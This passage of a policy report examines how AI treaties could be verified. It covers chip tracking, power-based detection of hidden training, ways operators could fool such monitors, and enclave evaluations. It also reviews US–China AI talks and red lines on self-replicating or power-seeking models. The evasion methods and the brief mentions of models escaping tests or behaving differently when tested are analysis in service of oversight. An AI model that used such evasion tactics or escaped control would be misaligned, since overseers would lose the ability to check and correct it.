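Researchers have built a rudimentary method for locating Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own for newer models. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The method cannot locate an unplugged chip.

### How many checks are enough

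Suppose that a country declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere. A randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being in place, and the chance that k checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99ᵏ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, 0.99ᵏ must be no more than 0.05:

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 checks.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the stock, so a country with a million chips would also need 299. It does depend on how reliable each check is, and would double to 598 if replicas fooled the inspector half the time.

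Suppose the country declares a million chips, keeps them all in place, and runs another 10,000 at an undeclared site. Random checks on the declared chips will not detect the undeclared ones, even if inspectors examine all million. The SIPRI laboratory visits of the 1960s had the same limit. So did early nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on individual facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

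The verifier could draw the sample from the manufacturers' records instead of the country's declaration. The hidden chips would then be 10,000 out of 1,010,000, and 302 checks would be enough if the records were complete and somebody had to account for every chip. Without such records, inspectors have to search buildings. If the hidden site is one of 1,000 plausible buildings, they must visit 950 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

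Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a verification system to fail. Manufacturers' records could help, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors. But tracking would start late. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips already produced, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

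### Watching from outside

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look unusual for a building of its size. One program that searches satellite images for data centres detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

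Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on what an agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, but only 29 days to reach 10²⁵. Satellites could therefore help to enforce the loosest of these limits but would be poorly suited to enforcing the stricter ones.

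At a known site, verifiers need to find out what the chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that can usually recognise training from the chips' reports of their own power use and temperature. But the operator's software produces these reports and could replay old ones.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around the cables that feed an Nvidia H200. Training stands out because the chip periodically pauses its other calculations to update the weights. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same type of chip but records only the permitted work and treats anything unlike it as suspicious, so the method does not require guessing how a cheat would disguise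 training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a meter that measures the power supply of a whole site. When many chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's load rises and falls about once a second.

| Study | Test | Result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one real chip running 17 language models and 25 other workloads | Classified 97 per cent of recordings correctly | Slipping small updates in among ordinary requests: 48–88 per cent caught, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule |
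| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one real chip | Caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds | Training while the inspector records the permitted work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with 1 per cent false alarms | Varying the work in each cycle: at least 87 per cent of runs still caught over a day |

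Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The tricks that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and in small trials the best way of fooling the site meter required 93 to 267 per cent more computing for the same result. Muffling a nuclear test similarly took extra work, since the tester had to dig an enormous cavern.

The evidence is still thin, since two of the studies used a single chip and the third did not use a real data centre. A site meter would also respond to other machinery that cycles once a second. Kimpson's method is vulnerable at the start, when the inspector records the permitted work. Adding a minute and a half of training to a 28-minute calibration recording made the monitor miss one kind of disguised training completely. It still detected undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it that way would have thought it was working.

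Power readings are a much worse measure of how much computing took place. The difficulty resembles the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, when the same bomb gave different signals in different rock, but here the operator controls the conditions that affect the reading. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and the data. Suppose that a declared operation can legitimately use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. An operator who runs 100 of them at 1 unit each can claim that they used 1.5 each, which leaves 50 units for hidden work. If hidden operations use half a unit each, that is enough for 100 of them.

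Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A disguised schedule that used as much energy as honest work hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still be the output of about 5,900 chips, which is large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition.

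### Recording and re-running

The re-running would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares each job, including its code, data and number of chips, and saves the weights at regular intervals.
2. The developer gives the verifier a hash of each record, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the record but changes if anyone alters it.
3. The verifier picks a stretch of the job at random.
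4. A computing centre that both sides trust repeats that stretch and compares the results with the saved weights.
5. The verifier adds up the confirmed work and compares it with what the site's chips could have done.

The last step matters most for detecting hidden training. A site with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the verifier can account for 95 per cent of them, the rest is equivalent to 1,000 chips running for the full 90 days.

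A cheat could declare an innocent-looking job whose code and data conceal its real purpose. Repeating an AI calculation also often gives slightly different results, and a cheat could hide information in the differences. Rival governments do not yet have a computing centre they both trust, and Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey of such methods, lists proof of training among the techniques that still need research. It finds that the mechanisms most ready for use mainly support monitoring and administration, while treaties would need the less mature ones.

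*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for collecting the hashes. It would sit on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world, hash whatever passed and send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter would let the operator watch the same line and confirm that nothing else was leaving. The device resembles the black box of 1962 but improves on it, because neither side has to trust the other's electronics. With 3,200 random challenges, the verifier would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not stop the work itself. It is still a design, though the team thinks a few engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

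Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler physical limit. Inspectors would divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Answering users' questions requires little data to move between groups, but training a large model across them requires a great deal. Engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limit will become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

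### Testing a model without seeing it

An agreement might require governments to test each other's models for dangerous abilities. Developers do not want to hand over their weights, and testers do not want to reveal their questions, because a developer could train a model to pass the test. Both could stay secret if the test ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. The hardware signs a statement of what it ran.

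Secure enclaves are the only proposal that organisations have already tried on each other's real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by staff from Anthropic, the British government's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. They used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of biology questions. The process took 28 minutes, and all but 71 seconds were spent agreeing and approving the test.

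In a 2026 pilot, the American evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers never saw the weights and Google never saw the prompts or the answers. The enclaves used for the test ran in Google's own cloud. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar tests.

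A developer could still cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart would prevent this by checking that the code and weights match those in training or deployment, which requires some access to the developer's data centre. An enclave also doesn't help with models that behave differently when tested, and its security depends on the chip and whoever vouches for it, which in 2024 meant Nvidia and Microsoft. That arrangement would probably not satisfy Beijing.

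### Objections

If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, rules on large stocks of chips will miss them. Baker and colleagues reply that leading developers still use more chips each year, despite efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1, and that the threshold can rise with their use. This answers the objection only for the leading developers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that any given dangerous ability takes less computing power over time, so a rule meant to prevent it needs an ever lower threshold, and small hidden sites are the hardest to find. Checks on chips can delay the development of dangerous models, but nobody has shown for how long.

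Copying is a harder problem than training, because once a model is trained, a thief or a willing employee can copy the weights, and a few chips can run them. Checking for training is closer to inspecting for chemical weapons, while finding a stolen model is closer to finding a vial of anthrax. Scher and Thiergart propose guarding the weights so strictly that they never leave a monitored data centre. This would not cover models whose developers publish the weights, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

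Governments and companies will also worry about what inspectors learn. Hashes and enclaves limit what is revealed, but sensors may not. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the design of AI models and even users' text. Like the detector on the *Slava*, an instrument good enough to identify the work may also expose how it is done. A slow meter at the edge of a site probably reveals much less than a fast probe on each chip, which is a reason to prefer it even if it detects somewhat less.

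The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese officials regard this as an attempt to contain their country. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that chips sold there could have tracking functions or back doors. Some papers on verification will not reassure Chinese officials. Avellar and Grunewald call export controls "an indispensable tool" for shaping frontier AI and present location checks mainly as a way to enforce them. Scher and Thiergart say export controls would make verification easier because fewer governments would need to take part.

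Baker and colleagues reply that verification could loosen the restrictions, since Washington might replace sweeping bans if it could check how buyers used the chips. Beijing would still have to accept inspection in return for permission to buy them. A reciprocal arrangement would be easier to defend. Location checks that rely on Nvidia's servers send the results to an American company, whereas power meters and a jointly run computing centre could work on the same terms in both countries.

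Joint work between the two countries has so far produced requests and research agendas, but no verification tools. At Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists called for verification research and named independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms on chips as possible methods. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which covers secure infrastructure for evaluations, had contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Oxford group co-hosted the Shanghai workshop three weeks after publishing its report on verification, but the workshop's announced subject was crisis coordination.

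The designs and measurements come from researchers in the United States, Britain, Australia and a few other countries. The enclave pilots involved American, British and Singaporean organisations, and none of the experiments had a listed Chinese partner. AI has had no equivalent of the seismic stations of 1986, where American and Soviet scientists worked on the same instruments.

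## What governments have agreed on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China endorsed a common text on AI before they held official talks on the subject. In November 2023, both joined the declaration of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. Later that month, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official channel to that meeting.

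### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Delegations met once under that arrangement, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a team led by the Chinese foreign ministry, and they issued no joint statement. The United States said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that it had complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. China called the exchange professional and constructive, and said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither government named a risk that the two had agreed to limit.

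Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and the White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also pledged to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese record of the meeting included the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

The nuclear sentence agreed in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and "maintain" implies that both countries already keep humans in control of it, so neither had to change anything. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 went further, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. If a program reading radar and satellite data wrongly reported an incoming attack, a president with ten minutes to respond could believe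 it and order a launch. This would meet the Lima requirement because a human made the decision, even though no human had time to check the information behind it.

### Did unofficial talks make the nuclear sentence possible?

Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre until 2020 and then joined unofficial talks on the subject, told NPR that years of track two dialogue "on this very topic" had made the agreement possible. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue fits his description. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that ran the Chinese half, dates the joint work to October 2019, five years before the Lima agreement.

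The dates of the official steps, however, leave less room for the unofficial ones than Shanahan's account implies:

- In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Posture Review followed in October.
- In February 2023 Washington put a similar promise into a declaration on military AI that it invited other countries to join, but it dropped the sentence from the version it released that November.
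- Shortly before the San Francisco meeting of November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command. They announced no such pledge.
- On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American promise.
- In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul. It included human control over nuclear weapons use. China attended but did not endorse it.

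Washington therefore did not get the idea from Beijing's experts, or need a private channel to tell Beijing what it wanted. Any influence must have been on the Chinese side, which declined a text containing the promise in September and accepted the promise in November. Factors other than track two could explain the change. The Lima sentence was shorter and stood almost alone, while the Blueprint contained many other provisions on military AI. Beijing often prefers a bilateral or United Nations statement to a document from a forum organised by others. Both leaders also had reason to want a result from their last meeting before Biden left office.

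In July 2024 China suspended its official arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. This lends Shanahan's account some support, since unofficial meetings were then among the few places where specialists could still discuss nuclear command. Chinese experts may have become convinced there that the sentence was not a trap, and told their government so. But Shanahan cited no meeting, paper or official, and no Chinese official source seems to confirm his account. The unofficial meetings quite possibly made the sentence familiar in Beijing, but the evidence does not support his "only possible".

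Sarah Beran's account of the military talks is better evidence because it describes how American officials floated ideas in track two and then negotiated over them formally. China had broken off direct contact between the two armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beran told NPR that the ideas concerned what resumed talks might look like, "at what level, what the topics would be". In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restart high-level contacts, regular defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and calls between regional commanders.

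The outcome is also easy to check because the other side either attends or doesn't. But the ideas came from Washington, which used the channel to avoid making an offer that Beijing could publicly refuse. Beran did not say how the Chinese participants reported the conversations at home. She also has some stake in this account, as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, which runs several such dialogues, but she claims less than Shanahan does.

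### Three agreements in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. According to CISS, they held "constructive exchanges" and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. People's Daily Online's *AI for good: major countries should shoulder their responsibility* describes the decision in almost the same words. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) also reports the agreement and calls the planned meeting the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. The official dialogue of 2024 had therefore gone more than two years without a second round.

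The White House emphasized different aspects of the summit. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with stability and confidence for businesses and consumers, and a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an assessment by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals. Specialists in a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were unsure what the new channels would produce.

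The promised dialogue began within the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry's 24 September announcement that the two sides had discussed AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Diplomats and national security officials had handled the subject in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now led the American side. Including AI in the trade talks gave it a regular place on the agenda, but the officials discussing it were also negotiating tariffs.

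Xi was in Washington that week, and the two governments published separate accounts of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the passages side by side. In the White House account, the two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. In the Chinese account, they agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the same purpose. Both accounts include a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, which the White House calls SI incidents and the Chinese government calls AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November, and the Chinese government promised one in November.

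"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it. The difference could matter because researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. Under a literal reading of the two texts, a serious failure of an ordinary model could count as an AI incident but not an SI incident. Nobody seems to intend this, but careful drafters would have fixed it.

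The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

Negotiators left the details of the AI channel for November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, quotes people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been too short in September. It lists what the next round had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report. Its writer had also spoken to a leading participant in the track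 two talks. The list is unofficial, but it is the most specific agenda published for the channel.

On 10 November Bessent described the American plan in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, the organisation Beran was about to lead. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying the work had already begun.

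It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 17 November. A caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a legal scholar's article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, did the same a week later, after the Shenzhen summit. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or published any decision from one. Officials may have met privately, counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or delayed the session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

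The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did produce a new undertaking, at least in the American account. Bessent gave it in a television interview the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports from Reuters. He put it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
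- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first version but not the others, unless somebody classed the skirmish as major. "Involved" is vague too, because an officer who approves a plan in the morning is involved in everything the machines do that afternoon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so even the strictest version might change American practice only a little.

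The Chinese accounts do not mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese-language version, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence as a field for cooperation, alongside farm goods and energy. Both versions report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. That plan might contain the military undertaking, but neither version mentions AI in connection with the plan.

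Xi's phrase about human control is standard. Chinese government experts used it in a set of ethical norms for AI in September 2021, and the foreign ministry repeated it in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The phrase is general enough to include what Bessent described, but it does not confirm his account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Both governments published the Lima sentence, so it is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding, which only one of them has described.

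Trump's support for rules was also limited. On the day of the meeting, Euronews reported that he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### Where official texts resemble the scientists' red lines

IDAIS scientists published their Beijing red lines in March 2024. On 21 May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", to explain how it would stay below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not.

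On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement in Seoul about which AI risks were severe enough to need thresholds. China did not sign it. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide for developers, service providers and users, and a second version followed a year later. Some of the subjects in the framework overlap closely with those in the Seoul statement.

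| Subject | IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Ministers, Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese framework, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | No system should do it without explicit human approval and assistance | A severe risk if it happens "without explicit human approval or permission" | A possible future risk |
| Gaining power | No system should unduly increase its power and influence | Covered only in part, as evading human oversight | A possible future risk, including acquiring outside resources |
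| Weapons | No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | A severe risk if it meaningfully helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons | A risk that AI helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |

The scientists' and ministers' texts match most closely on AI systems copying themselves. Both use the unusual qualification "explicit human approval", and they appeared within ten weeks of each other. A drafter in Seoul may well have read the Beijing statement. But the ministers called the danger "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term of an American testing group, ARC Evals, which had examined GPT-4 for this ability before its release in March 2023. Anthropic used the same idea in its published policy that September. The ideas could also have reached the ministers through Yoshua Bengio, who helped convene IDAIS and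 was also chairing the international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version the British government released days before the Seoul summit. Given these shared sources, the similarity cannot show that IDAIS influenced the ministers.

The Chinese framework probably drew on older ideas as well. Computer scientists had argued since at least 2008 that a capable system would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, whatever its goal. The framework also raises the possibility of AI becoming self-aware, which the Beijing statement does not. IDAIS participants presented their statement to senior Chinese officials six months before the framework appeared, so it may have influenced the framework, but establishing that would require a record of the committee's drafting.

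The resemblance to the company commitments is mainly structural, since both rely on thresholds that a developer must not cross. The IDAIS scientists later said in Venice that they were building on company policies, so on this point the companies seem to have influenced the scientists.

The United Nations text differs most from the others. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The founding resolution restricts both to non-military uses, so the Dialogue could not have taken up the Lima sentence or the Shenzhen understanding. Its members discuss safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source software and help for poorer countries, and its chairs write a summary. The Dialogue does not forbid any capability. The Global Call for AI Red Lines had expressed hope that the meeting would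 define red lines, but the Dialogue's mandate never included that.

### Could anyone identify a breach?

These texts do best on the third of the four questions. Officials took up human control, which now appears in several official documents. The texts do poorly on the fourth question.

| Text | What would clearly break it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | A computer deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons | Nobody outside the country concerned, until the weapons were used |
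| Beijing, May 2026 | Not opening the dialogue | Anyone |
| Washington, September 2026 | No exchange in November, or no channel | Anyone, if governments announce their meetings |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unclear, because no agreed wording is public | Probably nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Not publishing a safety framework by February 2025; exceeding a threshold the company set | Anyone for publication; mostly the company itself for the thresholds |
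| Chinese framework, September 2024 | Nothing, since it gives advice | Not applicable |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing, since members only exchange views | Not applicable |

The clearest obligations are to hold meetings and publish documents. At Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit in February 2025, and outsiders could see who missed the deadline. METR, the successor to ARC Evals, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, while 20 had signed the commitment. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty. Those that published chose their own thresholds, so two companies can keep the same promise while accepting quite different risks.

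The Washington agreement creates a channel but no obligation to use it, so a government that kept quiet about a model escaping its test environment would not break any published term. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify a message or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes noted that the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

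Governments have written clearer rules for reporting nuclear incidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised advance notice of some missile launches. Each side had to use judgment about unexplained incidents, but it knew roughly what to report. An equivalent rule for AI might require notice within 24 hours when a model copies itself to a computer that its developer does not control, or when a developer finds that its system has entered a foreign network. A country that later discovered such an intrusion itself could then ask why it had not been notified.

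That is a weak form of checking, since it works only after harm has occurred and only if the victim can identify the system responsible, but it is more than any existing text provides. Methods that could confirm what a developer is training, or which model it has tested, are still being researched, and no government has agreed to install them.

### Arguments over channels and pledges nobody can check

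Supporters of the incident channel argue that it costs almost nothing and that the two governments need to practise talking before a crisis. Kelly and colleagues' title calls for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. A sudden cyberattack by a runaway Chinese model could look to Washington like an attack by the Chinese state, and a prompt message might prevent retaliation. Bessent described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems.

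Another reason, according to 玉渊谭天, is that reports create a record of cases. Without one, neither government can tell how such incidents develop or which precautions work. Aviation authorities learn from near misses in much the same way, although they can require pilots and airlines to cooperate.

A channel also puts some pressure on governments to collect information at home, because a government cannot warn another about an incident that its own companies have hidden from it. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the state could test ways to build trust while federal cooperation moved slowly. State officials have no authority to run an incident line with Beijing, but they could work out what a useful report contains.

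The case against a technical line starts with how the United States and China have used earlier channels. China stopped military contact after Pelosi's visit, refused a call between defence ministers in February 2023 after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, and suspended arms control talks over Taiwan in 2024. A government that treats talking as a favour will be tempted to withdraw it in a crisis, when the channel matters most. Supporters can reply that the military talks did resume, and that a line staffed by computer security specialists might attract less political attention than a call between ministers, but neither point shows that Beijing would answer.

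Governments also have little incentive to send an honest message, because reporting that a model has escaped reveals how capable it is and how poorly its developer guards it. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident in 1986 until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout. Within months, countries negotiated a convention on early notification, and they could rely on radiation crossing borders to expose a state that stayed silent. An AI system copying itself between computers in one country gives neighbouring countries no comparable signal.

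American and Chinese officials may not worry about the same incidents. NPR reported that American officials tend to think about cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese officials think about the stability of their political system and their dependence on foreign hardware. A leak of politically forbidden material might count as a serious AI incident in Beijing but not in Washington. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy and took part in several track two meetings in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2026, found more common ground there and described a sense of "shared vulnerability". But she said people spoke candidly partly because they did not have to reach a public consensus. An agreed definition would require one.

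Abiri thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, since a warning line operates only once something has gone wrong. Bessent expects an exchange on testing before release, which would be a start, but sharing best practices leaves each government free to ignore what it hears.

The credibility of an unverified pledge depends largely on whether a government would gain by secretly breaking it. Few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war without them, so each side can have some confidence in the other's promise in the Lima sentence without inspections. Still, a leader who fears a surprise attack may be tempted to automate retaliation so that it happens even if nobody in the capital survives to order it. Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic system for this purpose in the 1980s, but the version they built, Perimeter, kept duty officers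 in a bunker to make the final launch, apparently because the Soviet leadership wanted a human involved even though no treaty required one.

The Shenzhen understanding is harder to trust without some way of checking it, because keeping it means giving up a military advantage to a rival. An army that lets its drones choose targets without waiting for approval will react faster than one that does not, and each side has reason to suspect the other of doing so. Bessent insisted that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called an American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

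Defenders of such pledges can still argue that they help officials inside each government object to an autonomous weapon. A Pentagon lawyer or a Chinese staff officer can point out that the president has promised human involvement, which would be valuable if the promise appeared in an order or a budget rule. For Shenzhen, the lawyer would have to cite a television interview, and the staff officer would find nothing on military decisions in the published Chinese account of the meeting.
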